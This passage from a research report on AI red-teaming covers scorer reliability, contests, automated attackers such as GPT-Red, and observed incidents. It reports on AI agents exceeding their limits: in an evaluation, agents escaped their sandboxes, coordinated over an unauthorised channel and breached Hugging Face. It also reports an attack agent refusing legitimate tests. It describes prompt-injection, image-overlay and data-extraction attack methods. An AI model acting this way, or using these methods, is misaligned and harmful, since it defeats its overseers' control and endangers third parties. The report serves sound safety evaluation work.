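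To check the scorers, Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand. The largest error was garak's on Command R, in a category that includes prompts meant to draw out biased text. garak reported an attack success rate of 23%, with a margin of error of 26 percentage points, which Brokman and colleagues equate with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. The 37% figure rests on few labels, since 90 prompts from two kinds of attack represented a category of 2,852. They labelled only replies with a clear outcome, so the scorers would probably do worse on the rest. They rated PyRIT's scorer the most reliable, but some of its printed margins are as small as 0.01%, which is implausibly precise for 120 labelled prompts.

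String matching fails because it ignores context. One jailbroken model replied that it was willing to make unethical content, and Giskard's rule counted the reply as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical". garak missed another successful attack because its rule required a name followed by a colon, and the model left out the colon.

A language model used as a scorer can take context into account and still apply the wrong test. One attack prompt asked for an ordinary answer and an unrestricted one. PyRIT's scorer identified the forbidden information in the second answer but counted the attack as a failure because the first answer was a refusal. Giskard uses one model to write requirements and another to check responses against them. In one case, the target refused to help hack a school's computers, but Giskard counted the attack as successful because the refusal didn't include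 a required way for users to report problems.

Both garak and PyRIT now have ways to measure such errors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a report on each detector's precision (the share of flagged replies that are real successes) and recall (the share of real successes that it flags). garak also offers detectors that use a language model, although at least one defaults to Llama 3 70B, which is now old. According to Rubinlake's *Garak Assess*, most garak detectors still look for keywords or use a classifier, so people need to review the hits.

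Microsoft (2026) explained in April how the PyRIT team tests its scorers against human labels. *Scorer metrics* lists separate figures for agreement among human labellers, among repeated runs of the scorer, and between the labellers and the scorer. CSET had found nothing about reliability in the tools' documentation, but the documentation for these two tools now covers it. A scorer's record on Microsoft's data may not carry over to another company's product, but *Scorer Evaluations* shows how a team can run the same check on its own labelled replies. The check is especially useful for multi-turn attacks, where a scorer that wrongly reports success can stop the conversation before the attack actually succeeds.

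### Eight scorers on the same replies

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, separated the scorer's effect from the attack's. They first reviewed how red-teaming papers define harm. In June 2025 they searched the main language, computing and AI venues, found 433 papers and kept 76 that red-teamed text models or agents. Sixty-six of these reported an ASR, but only five had their own definition of harm. Twenty-three gave no definition, 23 took one from earlier work, and 18 left the decision to the scoring model. The review covers only part of the field because it mostly leaves out preprints, industry reports and jailbreak studies that don't use the term "red teaming".

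The experiment used all 520 AdvBench requests, two attacks and two open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One attack was GCG, run with less computing power than in the original paper. The other, refusal-direction ablation, alters the model so that it stops refusing. Wan labelled all 1,040 GCG replies by hand and counted 48 successes. The team then ran eight scorers on the same replies: a list of 37 refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four sets of instructions.

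| Scorer | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | κ with human labels | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
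| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

The lowest and highest rates, 1.9% and 7.7%, come from the same 520 replies by Llama 3.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

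Here p_o is the share of replies on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reports a success. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. OpenAI Moderation matched the human label on 960 of the 1,040 replies (92.3%), but its κ is only 0.21 because nearly all the replies were failures, so chance alone would give 90.3% agreement. A scorer that called every reply a failure would match 95.4% of the labels and have a κ of 0.

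κ also reveals mistakes that cancel out in the ASR. GPT-4o with a scale and no criteria reported 48 successes, exactly as many as Wan did, but 16 of them were false and it had missed 16 real ones. A company could get the right rate from this scorer and then spend its time fixing the wrong replies.

All eight scorers agreed on 89% of the replies, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that humans had labelled as successful attacks.

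These disagreements could change which model looked safer. The human labels showed little difference between the two models, and six of the eight scorers put them within one percentage point. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It had missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, including 14 where the model replied to requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, and that difference was significant. It receives only the reply, not the request, and it flagged 32 apparent refusals by Llama 3, most of which mentioned bombs or other weapons.

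The cutoff for success also affects the results. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as success. When only a 5 counted, as in some published papers, the same scores gave an ASR of 1.3%, and κ fell from 0.65 to 0.31. The scorer with a 0–10 scale was less sensitive to the cutoff because it gave mostly very low or very high scores.

Some of these differences are plain errors, such as flagging a refusal, but others come from different ideas of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 once told an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o scorer treated it as parody. Wan's own rule depended on how serious the request was. For weapons or hacking, Wan counted any answer that gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work,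 but fake news had to be believable enough to cause harm. Lempinen and colleagues had asked whether a reply could realistically help somebody commit the act, so they might have rejected some replies that Wan accepted. *RASET* (2026) compared several scorers with human judgement and found that scorers that ignored answer quality tended to count garbled or useless text as a success.

Large differences between attacks appeared with every scorer. All eight gave refusal-direction ablation rates between 66% and 97%, far above GCG's. A team could therefore use any of them to find out which of these attacks is stronger, but not to choose between two models whose rates differ by a few points.

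The experiment is limited because its targets date from 2023 and 2024, one person supplied all the labels, and with only 48 successes, changing a few labels would noticeably alter κ. Wan and colleagues treat their labels as one stated reference point, not as the truth. The scorer with the highest κ may simply have used the criteria closest to Wan's.

### Why some scorers agree with people

Several recent studies report much better results. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, two people labelled 235 items that a model had also judged. The two people agreed at a κ of 0.77 to 0.80, depending on the task, and the model agreed with the final human labels at 0.69 to 0.80.

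Scorers did best in tests of agents where someone had specified what would count as success. For *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), experts listed the actions that would make each task's attack a success. On 250 tasks, the scorer's agreement with independent experts was κ = 0.945 for one agent and 0.864 for another. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a study of web agents, gave its scorer a success condition for each type of attack, along with the final state of shopping carts, orders and profiles. The scorer agreed with human reviewers about attack success on 91% of 1,584 runs. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), an attack counted as successful only if its effect appeared in the record of the agent's actions. The paper's two scorers matched a manual audit on 94% and 98% of the sampled cases, and every error was a failed attack scored as a success. This approach suits the email assistant better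 than the legal chatbot, because a tester can check the assistant's outgoing mail.

Agents can be hard to score, however. *X-AgentRed* (2026) used two recent frontier models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, to score the same scenarios. The scorers had to decide whether the outcome was harmful, whether the condition that led to it was plausible, and whether the user's requests were innocent. For one target, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 reported harm in 46.0% of scenarios and GPT-5.6 in 23.6%. Both reported harm in only 19.6%. Better scoring models have therefore not solved the problem, at least for questions this open.

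Both scorers ranked the four targets in the same order, but each gave its own developer's model a lower rate than the other scorer did. This may not be favouritism, because GPT-5.6 gave lower rates on three of the four targets, and four targets are too few to tell. A buyer would still want to check for this pattern when a model developer owns the scorer, as OpenAI owns Promptfoo.

A scorer's test results depend as much on the sample as on the scorer itself. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with people at a κ of 0.90 on 97 replies. Some of these were easy to score, because in one test people judged that the undefended model always complied and the defended one never did. The same scorer reached 0.79 on Wan's labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Llama Guard 3 was one of four scorers whose average accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

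*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides the strongest evidence against model scorers, with 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five attacks. But people labelled only replies that another scorer, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals, the easiest replies to score. They judged 1,437 of the flagged replies (22%) harmful. The scorers' near-chance accuracy therefore applies to flagged replies, not to a whole test. Such replies still have a large effect on the ASR, especially for attacks that make many tries. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which samples many slightly altered prompts, had the highest ASR before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

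A scorer's inconsistency can help identify difficult replies. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model scored each reply five times. A human annotator agreed with the model on 79% of the sampled replies where all five verdicts matched, but only at chance level (κ = 0.01) where the verdicts were split. The annotator later relabelled 124 replies and gave the same answer on 93%, so one person could judge such replies consistently, although another person might have judged them differently.

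A scorer can also look accurate because the labels it is tested against use a similar definition of harm. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier on 596 replies from the dataset made to validate it. The classifier found 97% of the harmful replies, compared with 27 of 48 (56%) on Wan's labels. The two studies also used different replies, so the definition of harm may not explain the whole gap. Gao also tested three small language models as scorers, which found between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. Gao had not tuned the instructions given to these models, and larger models would probably do better.

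In technical fields, experts may agree with one another more than with a scoring model. For *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 tests of a model's defences and 50 potentially harmful replies. On the defence tests, the specialists agreed with one another at a κ of 0.71 and with the scoring model at 0.52. The scoring model ranked the replies in roughly the same order as the specialists did, so a team could use it to find the most harmful ones. But its harm scores averaged 18 points higher on a 100-point scale, so applying the specialists' cutoff to them would give a different attack success rate.

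Giving the scorer a policy doesn't always help. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that model scorers largely keep to their own boundary between safe and unsafe, even when their instructions set a different one. In the successful agent tests, the scorer had to recognise a specified action, which is easier than adopting a new definition of harm.

Matching human agreement is a weak standard when people disagree. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether models abandon their positions when a user challenges them with philosophical arguments. On 30 items, two people agreed with each other at a κ of only 0.395, and the scorer agreed with them at 0.405 to 0.469. Most of the disagreements were about cases where the model partly gave up its position, and the correct label for those was unclear.

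These results suggest that a team could reduce human labelling by running several scorers and reading every reply on which they disagree. In Wan's experiment, that would have meant reading 112 replies instead of 1,040. The team should also read a sample of the others, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which scorers agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

### How the brief changes what testers find

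Even a perfect scorer can judge only the attacks that testers try, and testers follow a written brief. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The briefs varied in 13 ways, including length, examples, definitions of harm and the time allowed. Some asked for any bad behaviour, while others named one risk and listed its subcategories. Two teams testing the same system for the same kind of harm could therefore receive briefs with almost nothing in common.

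Feffer and colleagues then simulated the effect of changing the brief. They took five real briefs from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 briefs. For example, the least detailed version might name only physical harm, the next might name loss of life, and the most detailed might name a particular poison.

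The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks for each brief and improved them with PAIR. The team ran every attack on five open models, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts gave usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored them.

| Property of the brief | ASR |
|---|---|
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |
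| Low, medium or high detail about the risk | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |

The researchers experimentally assigned only one of these properties, the level of detail, and its effect differed by type of harm. More detail lowered the ASR for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, the ASR fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at medium detail and then rose to 22.7%. Naming a severe physical harm probably triggers refusals, while naming a harm with weaker safeguards may help the attacker focus.

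The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker. Both came with the original briefs, so the comparison is between five documents that also differ in other ways. Definitions went with fewer successes, which is a problem for anyone who wants testers to have a clear threat model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may trigger safety refusals. A lower ASR doesn't necessarily mean a worse test, because a definition might also steer testers away from easy attacks that don't matter to the client.

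The effects are real but modest. The measured properties of the brief accounted for about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the target, the original brief and the kind of harm raised this to about 10%. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target. Naming a different harm in the brief also changes part of the threat model, so the 1.24 figure reflects more than wording. Feffer and colleagues say that nobody can interpret an ASR without its brief. That seems too strong given these numbers, but publishing the brief takes little effort and would tell readers which harms the testers were looking for.

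The study used one scorer throughout, and some of the gaps are only two to four percentage points. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that scorers' error rates change with the style of a reply, so if long briefs lead to replies in a different style, part of the gap could come from the scorer. Hand-labelling a sample of replies from each group of briefs would help to settle this.

The main patterns persisted when the team used an unnamed frontier model as the attacker and when they used it as a target, so the patterns do not depend only on small models. But all the testers in the simulations were models. A person given an example in the brief might copy it and stop looking, or might use it to understand what the client fears. People can also ask what an unclear instruction means. To measure the effect on human testers, researchers would have to give different briefs to comparable groups of people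 testing the same system.

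## Public contests and red teams' own reports: skill against automation

Language models did all the attacking in the experiments on written briefs. Public contests and companies' reports on their own red-teaming show what people can find, and a few compare people with automated attackers on the same targets. By mid-2026, a specially trained model found working attacks far more often than the typical contestant when someone had already set the scenario and the goal. None of the comparisons tested whether software could also choose the threat.

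### DEF CON in 2023 and 2024

The organisers ran the 2023 DEF CON exercise in partnership with the White House and wanted almost anyone to be able to take part. Participants looked for single prompts that would draw an unwanted response from several models.

The 2024 event, Generative Red Team 2, had one target and was mainly about how to report a flaw, according to CSET (2024). Participants used Inspect to send prompts to the model and compared its behaviour with its model card, the document that describes how the model and its safeguards should work. There was no standard definition of a flaw, so the organisers counted any behaviour that significantly violated the card. Because a model's replies vary, participants had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce bad output, whereas the 2023 event had rewarded proof that a failure was possible.

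The criterion still left room for disagreement about which violations were significant. A team of judges worked all weekend and assessed every report by hand. Inspect could send a prompt many times and record the replies, but it could not determine what the organisers meant by "significantly". CSET concluded that organisations automating such tests would probably still need subject experts. It gives no figures on how often the judges agreed or how well a scoring model would have done on the same reports. One of CSET's research fellows won the challenge, so CSET was not a detached observer.

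### Large contests against agents

Gray Swan runs much larger contests online. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers sponsored in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, competing for $171,800 in prizes. Each scenario gave an agent simulated tools and a set of rules, and contestants tried to make the agent break a rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and experts from the British and American government institutes handled appeals.

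The contestants succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. The paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. The ASR was 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside data and 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. Every model also failed repeatedly on every behaviour the contest targeted, so the rate by behaviour is 100%. The 3.4%, 12.7% and 100% rates all describe the same month of attacks, and which one matters to a company depends on how many tries its attackers get.

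A later Gray Swan contest resembled the email assistant more closely. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, and had to make the agent take a harmful action. In nearly all the scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide this from the user. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

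This contest had an unusually complete threat model, and it favored the attacker. Contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real outsider would have to find out both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message.

Contest rates also depend on who enters. Contestants chose their own targets and stopped when they liked, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. The organisers reduced one source of bias by hiding the models' names and varying which model appeared first. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, but some may have faced more skilled attackers than others.

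Hired experts are more predictable but expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven expert red teamers worked a total of 144 hours for about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 (13%) worked against at least one of several models, at about $52 per success. This rate is not comparable with the contests' rates, because a strategy had to work against only one of the models to count.

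### People with scripts and people without

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for automation. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues work for the security company Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, a website of capture-the-flag challenges. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 Crucible challenges involving language models. Users who automated at least part of their attack solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

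People ran both the automated and the manual sessions, but those in the automated group had written a script. People who can write one probably already know more about the subject. They also made many more tries, averaging 472.5 per automated session against 8.0 per manual session, and extra tries alone can raise a success rate sharply.

The method of sorting the sessions makes this worse, because Mulla and colleagues had to infer who was using a script. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier, in which the number of requests was also the strongest signal, and language models reviewed the likely cases. A persistent person typing quickly could therefore be labelled automated, and Mulla and colleagues concede this probably happened in some cases.

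The automated group was small, at 347 of roughly 6,600 user-challenge pairs. In 187 of these, users combined scripts with manual work and succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for automation alone. The paper nevertheless recommends combining human creativity with automation. These rates don't support that advice, though it may still be good, since users could have switched methods because the first one was failing.

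One automated session extracted protected data from a database on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. Someone working by hand obtained a hidden password on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a game. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 minutes for automated ones, but this gap may partly reflect which problems people chose to automate, since few would write a script for a problem they can solve by hand in two minutes.

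### Automated attackers on the contestants' own ground

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with automated attacks more directly, as part of a study of 12 defences. More than 500 people entered an online contest to get past some of the defences, and the team ran an automated search on the same kind of task. In the search, one language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks and another graded them. Both the contestants and the search attempted the same 29 scenarios.

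At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the 2025 automated search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. This compares many people with a single run of the search, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have improved its result considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, so the sample for comparing the search with individuals is small. The search beat two of them and did slightly worse than the best, who succeeded in 75%.

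The contest's other figures show that average success rates can mislead. When the organisers added a filter against prompt injection to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of successful submissions rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The rise probably came from different people attacking the two versions, or from attackers having learned from the first, since the filter is unlikely to have helped them. The prizes rewarded short attacks, which may also have led people to submit attacks that were less likely to work.

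In July 2026 OpenAI reported a much stronger automated attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained it by having it attack a range of other models that were learning to resist it. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and each defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of this type. On a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian's contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and human red teamers in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026).

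The 13% appears to be an average over the attacks people submitted, not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. If Nasr and colleagues had averaged this way, their human figure would have been far below 100%. GPT-Red, like the contestants, could also test its attacks on the target before submitting one. The ordinary GPT-5.5 model roughly matched the people when allowed one attack and no tests, and it improved considerably once it could test. Even so, a company that cannot assemble hundreds of contestants would find much more with GPT-Red than with a typical contestant. The result also means that a stronger attacker could exceed the contest's rates.

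| Comparison | People | Automated attacker | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | 47.6% | 69.5% | Challenges a user eventually solved, by hand or with some automation |
| Nasr and colleagues, everyone together | 100% | 69% | Scenarios that any person, or one run of the search, broke |
| Nasr and colleagues, best individual | 75% | 69% | Scenarios that one person, or one run of the search, broke |
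| Wallace and colleagues | 13% | 84% | Average success against GPT-5.1 |

The range in the second column, from 13% to 100%, comes largely from what each study counted as a human success.

OpenAI's earlier *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that automated red teamers tended to repeat known attacks or invent new ones that failed. This is no longer true of the best ones. After practising on a simulation, the automated red teamer GPT-Red attacked a working AI vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item and cancelling another customer's order.

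However, people had chosen those three aims and written the threat model for GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red could normally alter one tool's output or a few unprotected files, and automatic checks rejected attacks that broke the rules. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. OpenAI credits an early version with discovering a new class of attack, which imitates the target's reasoning, but entrants in Gray Swan's 2025 contest had already used something very similar.

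Hacking contests that do not test AI models show a related pattern. In a November 2025 event on the training platform Hack The Box, 958 human teams competed with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. The teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but the ratio was only 1.69 among the top 5%, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026). Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that the best human team finished all 36 challenges and the best AI team 32, although the leading AI teams were three to four times faster. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the best human team may no longer lead.

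### Microsoft's report on 100 products

A company's own red team has to choose its targets and rules, which are already set when a contest begins. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the five-part ontology that the team uses to record its findings. One of the paper's examples resembles the company email assistant.

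| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An assistant that summarises email |
| Actor | The person the team imitates | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps | An email with hidden instructions |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell instructions from data |
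| Impact | The harm that follows | The user clicks a malicious link and loses data |

The actor need not be hostile. In one operation, the team posed as distressed users, including one who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would respond. The ontology therefore fits the legal chatbot too. But it has no separate entries for what the attacker knows or what counts as success, so two teams could fill in all five parts and still disagree about the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues present the ontology as a step towards standard reporting and invite other teams to use only the parts that suit them.

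The report's main advice on planning is to start from the harm and work back to the attacks that could cause it. To do this, testers need to understand both the system and how it is used. For example, a small model that can't read encoded text does not need testing with encoded attacks. A model that summarises patients' records deserves more attention than the same model helping with fiction.

Automation helped mainly with scale. PyRIT let the team try many variants of an attack and repeat each one to see how often it worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues still relied on people to rank the risks, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm. They found that a language model could score results well enough for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but they brought in specialists for some results that neither the team nor a model could judge.

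The attacks were often simple. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused dangerous requests typed as text, but often complied when the team placed the same instructions over a picture. The team only had to think of trying the image input, which the model's safety training had covered poorly. They didn't need access to the model's parameters or a program to optimise the attack.

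Another operation chained simple steps into a more complex attack. The team used prompts in a less common language to learn which internal functions an application had. It then planted instructions that made the application write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. People wrote all these prompts by hand. A contestant who could only send messages to a model would have had no reason to look for such a chain.

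The report describes only five cases in detail. It gives no figures for success rates, hours worked, or how often a simple attack failed where an elaborate one worked. It is good evidence that simple methods can be enough against commercial products, but not that they usually are.

### Dreadnode's 674 attacks in three hours

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), a May 2026 paper from Dreadnode, describes an AI agent that takes over much of the technical work. A user states a goal in ordinary language. The agent then picks from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of rewording a prompt, writes and runs the code, scores the replies and produces a report. In a test on Llama Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, the agent started from 68 harmful or biased goals and ran 674 attacks in about three hours, averaging 11 tries each. The operator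 wrote no code, and the reported attack success rate was 85%.

The paper's breakdown suggests a success rate lower than 85%. The scorer classed 401 attacks as full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 as partial and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches the 573 attacks that scored at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it includes at least 152 replies that the scorer had classed as refusals. With a cutoff of 0.5, the rate would be 62.5%. The paper also gives rates of 100%, 100% and 96% for the three attack methods. These cannot average 85%, so they must count something else, perhaps goals instead of attacks.

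Moonshot AI's Kimi, a language model, both wrote the attacks and scored them. Dheekonda and colleagues accept that such scorers can overestimate harm, and their software lets people correct the verdicts. However, they report no comparison with human labels for this test. Because scorers' errors vary so much, even the 59.5% is uncertain.

The speed is easier to believe than the success rate, but the comparison in the paper's subtitle, *From Weeks to Hours*, has no measured baseline because no expert team tested Llama Scout by the older method. The paper also estimates that a full assessment with the agent would take days. The test covered three attack methods and two broad kinds of harm on a mid-sized model that was already a year old. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that such a test reveals little about the strongest current models.

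Dheekonda also told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because its underlying model judged the requests harmful. This was a reason for choosing Kimi, since models with stricter safety training decline to write attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm or weapons. Such refusals could leave the worst harms least tested. Dheekonda said skilled people still did better at long-range reasoning, at manipulation that depends on context, and on new kinds of system with little attack history. This is a notable concession because Dheekonda's company sells the agent, but it is an opinion rather than a measured result.

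### Whether automation replaces the skill or moves it

One reading of these results is that automation gives many more people access to testing. The operator of Dreadnode's agent did not need to program, and AI helped the best teams in the hacking contest least. Without special training, GPT-5.5, which any company could use in 2026, wrote attacks about as well as the average contestant. This is an improvement for a firm with an email assistant and no red team, because an automated attacker can try hundreds of malicious emails overnight.

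The other reading is that the scarce skill moves from writing attacks to choosing threats and judging results. Dreadnode's report on Llama Scout listed 232 critical findings, and someone has to decide which are real, which matter for the product and which the company can accept. Help Net Security warns that a team could easily mistake a dashboard of such findings for security. The operator did not have to choose the 68 goals, because they came from Dreadnode's dataset. A user who accepts those goals also accepts Dreadnode's view of what the target should refuse, which may have little to do with threats such as a leaked customer list.

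The evidence, especially from GPT-Red, now supports the first reading well for producing attacks within a fixed threat model. But OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so the best automated attacker has not widened access for anyone else. The second reading explains why DEF CON needed judges and Microsoft needed specialists. If it is right, automation could also worsen the shortage of trained people, because beginners usually learn judgement by doing the routine work that the tools now take over. However, most of the evidence for this reading dates from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody has given a current model an unfamiliar product, asked it to decide what to test, and compared its plan with an expert's.

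Nearly all the evidence comes from interested parties. Dreadnode and OpenAI built the automated attackers whose results they report, while Gray Swan runs contests for human red teamers and Hack The Box trains people to hack. Several of Dziemian's co-authors work for companies whose models were targets. These interests favour different conclusions, which gives some protection against bias, but each organisation chose which results to publish.

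Developers' spending is less open to selective reporting. OpenAI says it will continue human and outside red teaming alongside GPT-Red. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) reports that Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a new three-week bounty, sponsored by Reflection and other developers, in which people attack production agents instead of a contest's simulated ones.

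## Attacks and failures observed in deployed systems

Records of real attacks and failures are the most direct check on whether threat models describe the right opponent, because real intruders, unlike contestants, do not follow set rules about whom to imitate or what counts as a win. These records suggest two mismatches. Outside attackers seem to prefer methods that take less effort than the ones researchers study, and some of the best-documented incidents of 2026 involved no outside attacker.

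### Attackers who skip the mathematics

Much research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who computes gradients. A gradient shows which small change to an input would push the model's output furthest toward what the attacker wants. The attacker makes the change, computes a new gradient and repeats. GCG uses gradients to choose the characters it adds to a request. These attacks require the model's parameters or a good copy of the model.

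Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from industry and academia questioned this assumption in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). They could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

Attackers might not bother with gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detection, in which software watches a company's traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see the detection model's parameters and usually can't send it test queries. The measurements the model relies on also depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change just one. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the view that the most practical attacks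 are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

The finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because investigators usually see the altered file or traffic but not the method that produced it. An attacker who computed gradients might leave no sign of it. The paper also predates most attacks on chatbots.

Testers can adapt a gradient-based test to a less sophisticated attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may prefer fuzzing, or trying many changes and watching the result. To model such an attacker, it keeps the search procedure of GCG, a gradient-based attack, but picks the candidate changes at random. This can show testers how much of an attack's success depends on access that a real attacker would lack.

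Language models have made simple attacks even easier. An attacker who wants to get a company's accounts from an email assistant can write the instruction in plain English, and Microsoft's red team got dangerous answers just by overlaying text on an image. A company with limited time should probably test plain-language injections before optimised character strings.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

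In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It tested the models without some of the safeguards in its commercial products so it could measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes without internet access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board on an internal service and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used previously unknown software flaws and login credentials that were already exposed online. They gained administrator-level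 access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent accounted for most of this activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators.

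OpenAI's report includes a record of the warnings its staff received:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another on the internal service, and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | An alert led staff to the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that it need not stop |
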